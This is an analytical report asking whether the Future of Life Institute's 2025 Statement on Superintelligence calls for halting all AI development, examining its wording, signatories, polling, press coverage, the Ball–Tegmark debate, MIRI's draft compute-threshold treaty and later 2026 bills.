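# Does the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence call for a halt to all AI development?

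## What does the Statement on Superintelligence ask for?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, released the Statement on Superintelligence, a one-sentence open letter, on 22 October 2025. The statement calls for a ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform every human at nearly every kind of mental work. The ban would last until there is broad scientific agreement that superintelligence can be built safely and public support for building it. Some commentators read this as a call to stop all AI development.

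The statement drew many signatories with differing politics. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter for that month, *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, reports that they included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, eight Nobel laureates, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. Researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed, as did a couple of AI company executives. People who build AI for a living are unlikely to support a demand to end it, though this is only weak evidence of how they understood the text.

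More than 15,000 people had signed by the evening of the launch, and almost 65,000 by the end of October (the newsletter's headline rounds this up to "over"). FLI has published two higher totals since. One, on the website of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, is 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The other is 134,015, in a list of open letters on FLI's main website, at the foot of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). That list also includes a declaration from March 2026, so 134,015 is probably the more recent count, while 71,390 is close enough to the October total to date from soon after the launch. (The list misdates the statement itself to 22 September 2025, a month too early.)

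### The wording

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would stay in place until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence development "will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

The prohibition covers development, so a company could not build a superintelligence even if it kept the system private. It is less clear whether "development" includes research. It can hardly include all research, because the first condition requires scientists to reach a consensus on how to build such a system safely, which they cannot do without studying the question.

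The phrase "not lifted before" makes both conditions necessary, so a scientific consensus on safety would not end the prohibition if the public still objected. The wording does not require the prohibition to end once both conditions are met, so a government could still keep it in place. FLI also does not specify how broad the consensus must be, which scientists count, or whether "public" means one country's voters or every country's.

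A short paragraph headed "Context" appears above the sentence and begins: "Innovative AI tools may bring unprecedented health and prosperity." FLI then distinguishes superintelligence from those tools, saying that many leading companies aim to build it "alongside" them in the coming decade. FLI lists the worries this has raised, from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to human extinction, and says the purpose is to make it common knowledge how many experts and public figures "oppose a rush to superintelligence".

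The praise for AI tools is in the context paragraph rather than the demand itself, so someone who dislikes AI tools could still sign. But the context paragraph also defines superintelligence, so nobody can apply the demand without that paragraph.

The Statement on Superintelligence omits much of what a law would need. It sets no technical threshold, such as an amount of training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) above which a system would be prohibited. It names no enforcer and sets no timetable for starting or reviewing the prohibition. It also makes no demands about existing models or ordinary products such as chatbots, translation software and diagnostic tools. The missing detail drew immediate criticism. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, reported in its newsletter that Dean Ball and others had objected to the lack of any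 account of how a moratorium would work. The newsletter also reported that the blogger Scott Alexander and others had replied that statements of consensus motivate people to develop the details.

FLI also gave two different definitions of the superintelligence it wants to prohibit. The context paragraph defines it as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The launch press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), drops "significantly" and defines it more loosely as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks". FLI's website now dates this release 27 March 2026, although it is the announcement of the October launch.

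The two definitions differ more than they appear to. Suppose a model narrowly beats every human at sixty out of a hundred kinds of mental work and fails badly at the other forty. It would be a superintelligence under the press release's definition, but nowhere near one under the statement's. A prohibition based on the press release's definition would therefore cover general-purpose models much sooner.

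The choice between "most" and "essentially all" had little practical importance in October 2025. That month, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index, a test of real computer-based work projects, and the best AI agent could fully automate only 2.5% of them. Models have improved a lot since then, so the choice matters more now. The signatories endorsed the text with the stricter definition, so they should be held to that one.

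### How FLI and the signatories explained it

FLI seems to have expected the objection that it wanted to stop AI. According to its press release, the signatories want secure innovation, "rather than slowing down AI development", through controllable tools for specific problems in health, energy, education and other fields. Aguirre, FLI's executive director, said that "many people want powerful AI tools for science, medicine, productivity, and other benefits", but he objected to the race toward smarter-than-human AI that companies design to replace people. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore went further and called for speeding up part of the field, saying he wanted to "rapidly develop powerful AI tools" for curing diseases and solving practical problems.

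Still, FLI's denial is slightly overstated. FLI itself says that superintelligence is the stated goal of many leading AI companies. Prohibiting it would slow down part of their work, even if hospitals and schools could still buy AI software. FLI could accurately have said "not slowing down AI tools".

The signatories also disagree about what comes after the prohibition. Bengio sees it as a temporary stage. He wrote of what it would take "to safely advance toward superintelligence", which he thinks means designing systems that are fundamentally incapable of harming people. Moore called superintelligent machines "completely unnecessary", and the actor Stephen Fry called the goal "a frontier too far". They could all sign the same statement because its conditions for ending the prohibition might be met in ten years or never.

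The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt's comments only partly fit FLI's position. He said he wanted "specific AI tools that can help cure diseases, strengthen national security", which fits. But he then asked whether AI also needs to imitate humans, "groom our kids" and make fortunes from advertising, and said that this is what big technology companies mean by superintelligence. FLI means something different by the term. Gordon-Levitt was complaining about products already on sale, which a prohibition in the statement's terms would not affect. So at least one prominent supporter would like restrictions on present-day AI as well, but the statement does not include them.

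Two other signatories described the demand in ways that seem to contradict each other. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in the press release, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." He called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think might cause human extinction. Mary-Anne Williams, who holds a chair in innovation at UNSW Sydney, wrote in The Conversation that the statement was a "short, unequivocal call for a global ban", not a temporary pause.

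Williams is closer to the plain meaning of "prohibition", which is a ban. FLI itself uses the word "ban" in the headline of its October newsletter and in its press release, where Tegmark says experts "want to ban it". Russell has a point about how the ban is meant to work, since many countries forbid new medicines until someone shows they are safe, and few people would call that a ban on medicine. But his description covers only the first condition. A developer who met every safety requirement would still have to wait for public buy-in, which ordinary safety rules don't require.

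Williams overstates the text in a different way. She wrote that the signatories were calling for superintelligence *research* to stop, but the statement uses the word "development". She also added the word "global", though a ban in a single country would achieve little. She and Russell disagree about what to call the rule, but they agree on what it covers. She was just as clear as he was that other AI work should continue, since in her view medical breakthroughs, scientific discovery and personalised education do not require anyone to build an uncontrollable superintelligence.

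### The two statements of 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an earlier FLI open letter from March 2023, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the labs did not do so quickly, it asked governments to impose a moratorium. The letter said, "This does not mean a pause on AI development in general", but "merely a stepping back" from a race to ever-larger and less predictable models.

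Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023), a copy of the letter posted on the philosophy news site on 29 March, already contains that sentence, so FLI did not add it later to calm its critics. Two days after that post, the Future of Life Institute repeated in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking for a halt to all AI research and development, or to the use of systems already on the market. It suggested that the pause could apply to training runs above some amount of computation, which only a very small group of companies could reach.

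People misread the 2023 letter anyway. Russell, who had signed that one too, complained of a lot of misunderstanding in the World Economic Forum's short video *What The Letter Demanding To 'Pause AI Experiments' Is Really About*: "Some people say it bans AI research and so on". Given that history, it is surprising that FLI left any such disclaimer out of the 2025 text. The line about innovative tools partly makes the same point, but readers have to infer what the 2023 letter stated explicitly.

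The two demands also differ in substance. The 2023 pause would have interrupted work at the leading labs immediately, but it could have ended after six months. The 2025 prohibition would interrupt a training run only if that run counted as developing superintelligence, but it has no expiry date and could last far longer. Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the 2025 statement, distinguished the two in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* by calling the 2023 text FLI's "actual pause letter". The "for now" in his title is a fair summary of the conditions for lifting the prohibition.

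In form, the 2025 statement owes more to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* of May 2023, which was also a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. FLI also borrowed from its preamble, in which the Center for AI Safety called its text a "succinct statement" and said its purpose was to create "common knowledge" of how many prominent people shared a concern. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed the risk statement, and could do so comfortably because it committed nobody to stopping anything. FLI kept the brevity and the broad coalition but added a demand, which made the 2025 statement much more contentious and which it was too short to explain.

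### The poll

FLI released the statement together with a poll of 2,000 US adults, which the research firm Bryson Gillette conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) defines "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across "virtually all cognitive tasks". This definition is close to the statement's own and stricter than the press release's, so the poll answers are relevant to what the signatories want to prohibit.

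The Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of respondents opposed building superhuman AI, either "until it is proven safe and controllable" or permanently. 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development of advanced AI. Only 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible", an answer that FLI presents as support for the status quo.

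Tegmark said in the press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not show that 95% oppose one. Bryson Gillette classed 64% of respondents as "not bought in" to superhuman AI, 16% as ambiguous and 16% as "bought in", which leaves about 4% unaccounted for. The bought-in group combines the 5% who wanted maximum speed with roughly 11% who would let development go ahead through normal business processes. Tegmark's 95% seems to be everyone except the 5%, so it includes everyone who was undecided and those 11%, who might be content with companies competing as they do now. The defensible figure for opposition under current conditions is 64%.

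That 64% combines 30% who said never, a harder line than the statement's, with about 34% who would allow development once someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. The option the 34% chose resembles the statement's first condition but doesn't include the second, strong public buy-in. The poll does suggest that the second condition was far from being met, at least in the United States, where only 16% had bought in.

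The poll also found that 64% of respondents supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI development until developers prove it safe, which goes beyond anything the signatories asked for. The poll's questions about advanced AI covered expert-level systems, which would match skilled professionals without surpassing everyone. FLI called the support for a pause "even more significant" than the support for regulation and publicised it three days before the statement's launch. A reader who saw the poll and the statement together could easily have concluded that FLI had asked for the pause as well.

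## Who presented it as a call to stop AI, and how accurate was the press?

Sriram Krishnan, then an AI policy adviser at the White House, was the most prominent person to describe the statement as a demand to stop AI. News organisations were mostly more accurate. Of fifteen that covered the launch, including the Associated Press (AP), Reuters, Bloomberg and CBS, none reported it as a call to ban AI in general. Their most common error was leaving out one or both of the conditions for lifting the proposed ban on superintelligence.

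### Krishnan's "Stop AI" label

Krishnan's view of the statement mattered more than most because he helped with the Trump administration's attempt to write a national framework for AI rules. Dawn's *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026) described that work and reported in June 2026 that he would leave at the end of the month.

Soon after the launch, Krishnan called the statement a "Stop AI" letter while endorsing an argument by the AI policy writer Dean Ball about what enforcing a ban on superintelligence would involve. Zvi Mowshowitz reported the remark in his post on the statement, but he disagreed with Krishnan and quoted only those two words, so it is hard to know exactly what Krishnan meant. Krishnan may have meant that the ban would end up stopping AI, not that the signatories had asked for that.

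The label misdescribes the text, though, because the demand covers only superintelligence, and FLI praises AI tools in the passage just above it.

Mowshowitz replied that the statement does not ask anyone "to stop building ordinary AIs" or to stop using AI for a wide variety of purposes. He reads it as a narrow request not to build, under present conditions, anything that "might plausibly be a superintelligence". He is fairly credible on this because he does not defend everything FLI publishes. He refused to sign the 2023 pause letter, which he says was "absolutely, 100%" a call to restrain the development of new frontier models.

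His reading is slightly wider than the text. The statement would prohibit developing superintelligence, while he would also prohibit any step with "a substantial chance" of bringing it about. His version could apply to a company that meant to train an ordinary model, if the model might turn out to be superintelligent. A ban would probably have to work this way, since a developer may not know in advance what a training run will produce. But the ban's reach would then depend on how close people think superintelligence is.

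Mowshowitz also pointed out that Krishnan had said he did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) any time soon, let alone superintelligence. AGI usually means AI that matches humans across the full range of intellectual work, a lower threshold than superintelligence. If Krishnan is right, no company is close to building what the statement would prohibit, and a ban would interrupt very little for years. Mowshowitz argues more generally that if the forecasts of the statement's loudest critics are right, "any reasonable implementation would not pause or substantially impact AI development" for the next few years.

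This is a good argument against Krishnan, who can't easily believe both that superintelligence is far off and that banning it means stopping AI now. It is much less reassuring to people who expect superintelligence soon. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2025 that it could arrive within five years, and if it does, the ban would affect the leading labs fairly quickly. The argument also depends on the word "reasonable", since a badly drafted law could cover ordinary models even if superintelligence were far off.

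A commenter on Mowshowitz's post went further than Krishnan, asking whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met the statement's two conditions. The commenter concluded that the statement looked like an excuse to "stomp on" AI in general, "more or less forever". The suggestion that no technology had met the conditions is doubtful, because most households bought a television despite a moral panic about it. Even if nobody could ever meet the conditions, the result would be a permanent ban on superintelligence, and the commenter gave no reason why it would extend to the rest of AI.

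### Prisco's essay

Three days after the launch, the writer Giulio Prisco attacked the statement in *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (Mindplex, 2025). He called it a futile "attempt to halt the march of technological progress", which, taken on its own, sounds a lot like "Stop AI".

But Prisco described the scope correctly. In his next sentence, he says the proposed ban is on superintelligence. He then quotes the whole demand, including both conditions, and gives a definition close to FLI's. His one slip, which Williams also made, was to write "research" instead of "development".

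His objections are also about superintelligence, and none of them implies that the signatories want to stop ordinary AI software. He expects the statement to fail as the 2023 letter did, because investors and armed forces want the technology too much. If Western countries did ban it, he thinks the work would move to China, to states such as North Korea and to criminal groups. He also believes the only workable defence against a hostile superintelligence is a friendly one.

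Prisco wrote about halting technological progress because he believes that creating superintelligent "mind children" is humanity's "cosmic destiny and duty". For someone with that view, superintelligence is the most important thing technology could produce, so banning it would halt the progress that matters most. He understood what the signatories asked for and disagrees with them about values, though someone who saw only his opening sentence could easily miss this.

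### The news coverage

The fifteen outlets all published in English, though several are based outside the English-speaking world. Judged by their headlines and roughly their first two paragraphs, they divide as follows:

- Nine named superintelligence and at least one of the two conditions.
- Six named superintelligence but neither condition.
- None mentioned only "AI".

Five of the nine reports gave both conditions. Reuters' *US right-wing media figures, tech pioneers call for superintelligent AI ban* (2025) gives them in its first sentence, although its phrase "until the public demands it" is a stronger requirement than public buy-in. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* also opens with both. The other three give them by the second paragraph: AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), the Italian newspaper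 Il Sole 24 Ore's *Steve Bannon, Meghan Markle and 800 others call for a ban*, and Harrison Dupré's Futurism article *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon, Just Signed a Letter*.

Three of the other four reports gave only the safety condition: Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025), Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), and NewsNation's. Fortune's *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and 'AI godfathers'* (Nolan, 2025) gave the safety condition first and mentioned public buy-in further down. Leaving out public buy-in makes the ban sound like an ordinary safety rule. Bloomberg Law's first sentence weakened the demand further by replacing development with deployment, saying the ban would last "until that technology can be deployed safely".

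NewsNation's headline, *Meghan Markle, Prince Harry join call for AI 'superintelligence' ban*, is accurate, but the article mistakenly begins by reporting a call to halt "some AI tools". FLI uses "tools" for the systems it wants to keep. NewsNation corrected the impression two paragraphs later by quoting the demand.

AP and CBS were among the six outlets that gave neither condition, though both came close to passing. Associated Press' *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* (2025) has no conditions in its headline. The story, which Fortune also ran as O'Brien (2025), *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, quotes the full demand right after its second paragraph. CBS republished almost the same text, so the two are not really independent, but its own headline, CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking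 ban, for now*, does suggest that the ban would not be permanent. A slightly looser test would move both outlets into the first group and make the split eleven to four.

The remaining four were Euronews, Semafor, The National in the United Arab Emirates and The Nation in Thailand. Semafor's very short *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) doesn't mention the conditions. In The National, Combs's *Prince Harry, Steve Wozniak and Steve Bannon sign petition to prohibit AI superintelligence* (2025) opens by reporting a plain call for prohibition. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) has "halt" in the headline and "pause" in the text. Davies (2025) wrote for Euronews that the signatories wanted "a slowdown in the race" to superintelligence, which is milder than what they signed.

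A reader who wasn't told the conditions could think the ban was permanent, but would still know that it was about superintelligence. It is also hard to blame reporters for leaving the conditions out when the Future of Life Institute did the same in the headline of its October newsletter. Including them would not have made the ban sound less immediate. Gizmodo pointed out that both conditions "are currently lacking", so the prohibition would apply from the start.

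The coverage in these fifteen outlets shows no sign of widespread misreporting. But the sample is small and excludes social media, where Ball and his critics argued, so there may well have been worse coverage elsewhere.

### How a ban on superintelligence turns into a ban on AI

Krishnan's only reason on record for using the label is that he agrees with Ball, so any account of how the misreading arises is partly guesswork. There is some evidence for three explanations.

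The simplest explanation is that people shorten the phrase. Several outlets wrote "AI superintelligence", and dropping the second word leaves a ban on AI. NewsNation shortened it in the web address of its story, which contains "ai-ban" even though the headline includes "superintelligence". "AI" is also the more familiar word, while AP and CBS put "superintelligence" in quotation marks, as if readers might not know it. It seems likely that some readers remembered only "AI", but that is a guess, and one web address is weak evidence for it.

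The 2023 pause letter probably caused more of the confusion. Reporters connected the 2025 statement to it. The Decoder's headline called FLI "the AI Pause group", and AP and Semafor both mentioned the earlier letter. Harrison Dupré described the statement as one of several "please-stop-advanced-AI-development-until-we-regulate letters".

People have also shortened the 2023 letter more drastically than the statement. The letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4, but Semafor recalled it as "a six-month halt on AI training". Even the Center for AI Safety, which sympathises with FLI's concerns, called it a letter for "an AI training pause". Readers who remember it that way and then hear that the same group wants a ban could easily assume that FLI now wants to stop AI for good.

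Mowshowitz thinks some of this is deliberate. He says opponents have for years used the pause letter "as a club" against anyone who warns about advanced AI, by claiming they must want a pause. Krishnan may have been repeating an existing label. The label also suited his side of the argument, since he worked for a White House whose staff, according to AP, had tried to reduce limits on AI development. Neither point proves that Krishnan misdescribed the statement on purpose.

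The third explanation is that people treat the leading companies' AI work and the pursuit of superintelligence as the same thing. FLI encourages this a little by writing that superintelligence is the stated goal of many of those companies. In AP's story, O'Brien wrote that the letter was aimed at Google, OpenAI and Meta, which were racing to build AI "designed to surpass humans at many tasks". "Many" is a far lower threshold than FLI's "essentially all". Existing models beat most people at many tasks, so a reader who relied on AP's phrase could conclude that the ban would cover products already on sale.

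Other writers replaced "superintelligence" with "AGI", which is a lower threshold. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the signatories wanted to suspend the development of AGI, but the sentence it quoted from them does not mention AGI. The confusion is understandable because, as O'Brien noted, some people use "superintelligence" and others "AGI" for what the companies are working toward. But a ban on AGI would affect the companies sooner, because they would reach AGI before superintelligence.

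Prisco's essay shows how easily even a writer who knows the statement can confuse superintelligence research with work on AI tools. He argues that superintelligence research is too bound up with money and power for a petition to stop it. His evidence is that technology companies invest billions in "AI" because it promises things like automated economies and personalised medicine, but FLI would count at least the medicine among the benefits of AI tools. Prisco makes this shift within two sentences, and a hurried reader could make it too without noticing.

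## Would a ban on superintelligence stop other AI work in practice?

A ban on superintelligence would probably stop some work well short of superintelligence, mainly training larger general-purpose models. It would not affect most ordinary AI, though companies that sell chatbots could face new restrictions. Dean Ball, whose argument Krishnan endorsed when he used the "Stop AI" label, expects much broader damage.

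### Ball's objection

Ball is a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation and helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He debated Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who co-founded FLI, in Shapira's November 2025 podcast episode *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*.

Ball argued that a ban on superintelligence would require a law that defines it, and he expects any plausible definition to cover systems that people would want. His example was an AI that has solved the outstanding problems in mathematics and packed a century of progress in some sciences into a decade or less. It also speeds up AI research and is better than any human at law and coding. Ball guessed that such a system would exist by about 2030 and would not pose the dangers that worry Tegmark. But a nervous legislature could easily classify it as superintelligence.

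He said that in practice lawmakers would apply the ban to the model after next. If GPT-5 is today's model, they would accept GPT-6 and then decide GPT-7 was too scary.

Ball also thinks that researchers can't find out whether a superintelligence is safe by speculating. They would have to build at least large parts of it and test them in a confined setting, which the ban would forbid. A government would therefore have to exempt a chosen group, which would then hold a monopoly, perhaps as a "global governmental cartel". Ball fears this outcome, and when Shapira asked for his nightmare scenario, he answered "basically tyranny".

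The statement's wording addresses the definition problem better than Ball acknowledges. Under the statement, a superintelligence has to outperform everyone at essentially all cognitive tasks. GPT-7 could excel at mathematics, science, law and code, as Ball imagines, without meeting that definition.

However, legislators may not copy FLI's wording. In 2026, two members of Congress, Sanders and Casar, proposed a definition in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that covers any AI able to match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". That would easily cover Ball's system, and arguably some models already on sale. Company leaders are also making the word vaguer. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* (2026) describes Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk using the term on earnings calls. Ball's worry about drafting is therefore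 reasonable, even though the statement's definition mostly avoids the problem.

### Tegmark's alternative

Tegmark replied that the law doesn't need to define superintelligence. It could list harms that society won't accept and make companies show that their systems won't cause them. A developer might have to convince an "FDA for AI", modelled on the US medicines regulator, that its model won't teach terrorists to make biological weapons or overthrow the government.

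He gave nuclear power as an example. As he described the rules, a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before building a reactor. It can use any design that meets that target.

Ball said that this was no longer a ban but "a kind of licensing regime" for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Tegmark did not dispute the description. Ball had two complaints about it:

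- **Proof.** Aviation regulators don't ask a manufacturer to prove that a plane will never crash. They check specific things, such as what the turbine blades are made of. Ball doubts that anyone could write equivalent checks for a system that can do almost anything.
- **Scope.** A regulator set up to prevent catastrophe might end up requiring that a model cause no job losses, because threatened industries would use it to block competition.

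To illustrate the second complaint, Ball imagined the Supreme Court voting on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. He said he would expect all nine justices to clear a beneficial GPT-7, but a panel that included union representatives could easily block the same model if it were voting on whether the model might cost jobs. Tegmark accepted that signatories had many different worries, including jobs. He said he would be happy to start with a single light requirement that companies make a good quantitative case, before launching a model, that the model won't overthrow the US government.

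Ball is probably right that the ban's scope would grow, since the statement's supporters include people like Gordon-Levitt who object to products already on sale. Even if it never grew, Tegmark's scheme would go beyond the statement, because a rule about biological weapons would apply to chatbots that are far from superintelligent, and the signatories did not ask for such a rule.

The scheme is also weaker than the statement in one respect. A company that only had to pass a test before launch could still build a superintelligence in private, which the statement would prohibit.

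Licensing would not stop AI either, because a company could sell any model that passed. Tegmark wants to go "full steam ahead" with AI tools such as self-driving cars and the protein-folding system AlphaFold. He thinks the usual approach of fixing mistakes as they appear works well for such tools. But he also said companies should have to demonstrate that their tools are controllable, so even toolmakers might face some new paperwork.

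### The "until proven safe" clause

In an online exchange a few weeks earlier, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in part, Scott Alexander asked Ball why even the kind of ban Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. Ball replied that he would have stayed silent if the statement had said "we shouldn't do this ever". He objected to the "until proven safe" part because he couldn't see how existing research could proceed under it.

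Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI and signed the statement, was surprised. He had assumed that FLI added the conditions as a compromise, to make the text more appealing to people like Ball.

What Ball said in the debate helps explain his position. Under a permanent ban, nobody needs to work out how to build a superintelligence safely, but a conditional ban implies that someone will, and Ball expects a government-backed monopoly to do it.

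But "proven safe" is Ball's phrase. The statement's condition is broad scientific consensus, a lower standard than proof. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can prove a superintelligence safe, and thinks the realistic aim is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as people do with most technologies.

And even conditions that nobody could ever meet would only make the ban permanent, not broader.

Mowshowitz also reads the ban as covering only the "proximate cause" of superintelligence, not indirect contributions to it. Under this reading, a hospital could still train an image classifier, and a university could still teach machine learning, even if its graduates later join OpenAI.

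The statement can sensibly be read as calling for a ban only on superintelligence, but such a ban would be hard to enforce for long. Small improvements by many people make powerful AI cheaper to build, until one more routine-looking step is enough to produce superintelligence. Anyone who wants the ban to last has to decide what to do about the earlier improvements.

### What one detailed plan would stop

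The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, has drafted a detailed treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites the statement and presents the draft as what such a prohibition "could look like in practice". The treaty is MIRI's plan rather than FLI's, and people who signed the statement did not endorse the treaty by doing so.

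The draft mostly regulates training compute, which it measures in floating-point operations (FLOP):

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval from US and Chinese inspectors, plus monitoring |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Illegal |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Illegal |
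| Owning a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Legal only in a monitored facility |

Sixteen H100s, Nvidia chips for AI work, cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares a cluster of that size to one at a well-funded university lab. At full capacity, the cluster would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

These limits are very low. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to the same summary, so it would have used at least ten times the limit. A commenter on MIRI's post about the thresholds pointed out that the EU's AI Act sets its threshold for high-risk general models at 10²⁵ FLOP, and that California sets its threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶. Those laws put extra duties on developers of large models but do not ban the models.

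Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP, four times the limit. The rules would therefore make it illegal to train the model again from scratch, but people could still use it. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can recall models that are already public. A company could also adapt DeepSeek-R1 using less than 10²³ FLOP, about a fortieth of the compute used for the original training, though it would need approval for any run above 10²² FLOP.

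MIRI set the limits below the frontier because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need. Developers discover what a model can do only after training it, by which time it may be too late. The post compares this to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and says the driver should brake hard.

The draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, 10²² FLOP would achieve what 10²⁴ achieves today. Inspectors who started by monitoring clusters of sixteen chips would have to monitor single chips after about two and a half years, and eventually home computers.

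To avoid that, the draft restricts work on better training methods for general-purpose AI and on faster AI chips. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, would remain "permitted and encouraged". The length of a ban does affect its breadth in practice. The statement would still cover the same systems after thirty years, but enforcing it for that long would mean controlling either ordinary computers or much AI research.

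On frontier AI, this draft goes further than Ball predicted. He expected a ban to affect the model after next, but the draft would stop the next one and forbid companies to retrain some older ones. MIRI acknowledges that the agreement "effectively halts all work that pushes the frontier of general AI capabilities", possibly for decades.

The draft also comes close to the monopoly that Ball feared. Scher and colleagues list a "globally-monitored AI development project" among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions. They admit that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, but think the current course is riskier because it would leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the first superintelligence.

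A government could choose much looser limits. MIRI accepts large drawbacks for a wide safety margin because it believes that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely be catastrophic. It also says it isn't committed to these numbers. A limit above today's largest training runs would stop far less. But any ban that takes effect before training has to use a proxy for capability, such as compute, and allow some margin for error, so it would stop at least a few models that would have been harmless.

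Whether that downside is worth accepting depends mostly on how dangerous superintelligence is, and the two debaters' estimates are far apart. Ball put the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at around 0.01%, while Tegmark put the chance of losing control above 90% if companies can keep launching whatever they build.

### Four activities

The statement and the draft treaty agree on most kinds of AI work:

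| Activity | Under the statement | Under the draft treaty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training a medical-image classifier | Legal | Legal |
| Running a chatbot already on sale | Legal | Legal, in monitored data centres |
| Training the next frontier model | Legal, unless it would be a superintelligence | Illegal |
| Automated research aimed at superintelligence | Illegal | Illegal |

A typical medical-image classifier needs far less than 10²² FLOP, so its developers wouldn't have to report it. The treaty's technical body could also exempt larger medical projects, even those above 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to clearly exclude things like spellcheck and image recognition. This is a small example of the drafting problem Ball described, although the compute limits would protect the classifier anyway.

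The chatbot could stay on sale, but it would slowly become outdated because its owner could make only modest updates and could not replace it with a model trained above the limit. If inspectors could no longer tell whether a data centre was serving customers or training a new model, the operator would have to switch off the chips.

The ban would most clearly cover automated research aimed at superintelligence, because such research is development of what the signatories want to prohibit. A purely theoretical study might fall outside the statement's wording, but AI agents that design and train their own successors would not.

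The draft and the statement differ mainly over the next frontier model. The draft bans it regardless of its capabilities. Under the statement, whether it is banned depends on how likely it is to be a superintelligence, which has become harder to judge since October 2025.

### The line in late 2026

Today's best models already do much of what Ball expected around 2030, especially in mathematics and coding. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that AI is speeding up research, which Ball also expected, and that experts think superintelligence could arrive as soon as 2027. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released its model Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could qualify as AGI.

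This weakens Mowshowitz's assurance that a reasonable ban would barely affect AI development for the next few years, though it doesn't make Astra a superintelligence in the statement's sense. If superintelligence might be a year away, a ban as he reads it could already cover a leading lab's next big training run.

A ban might also restrict chatbots already on sale. Scher and colleagues focused on training because the models of August 2025 did not seem able to advance superintelligence much on their own. They warned that once a model can substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control how people use it as well. A treaty drafted now might therefore have to stop customers from using existing models for some kinds of AI research, though it could still let them use the same models to write emails or check contracts.

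## Have later bills and appeals asked for more than the statement did?

Most later bills and appeals have asked for more than the statement did. The main bills of 2026 would restrict AI that falls well short of superintelligence, and the broadest, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would also make the ban on superintelligence permanent. Treating these bills and the statement as a single demand greatly overstates what the signatories asked for.

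Two of the bills would ban superintelligence itself:

| | The statement | Sanders–Casar bill | UK bill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is banned | Developing superintelligence | Developing or deploying superintelligence, or any system with a listed "precursor" trait | Developing superintelligence in the UK |
| For how long | Until both conditions are met | Permanently | No end date in the drafters' summary |
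| AI below superintelligence | No restrictions | A pause on the largest models, then federal approval | Monitoring and limits on precursors |
| Who enforces it | Nobody named | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Nobody named in the drafters' summary |

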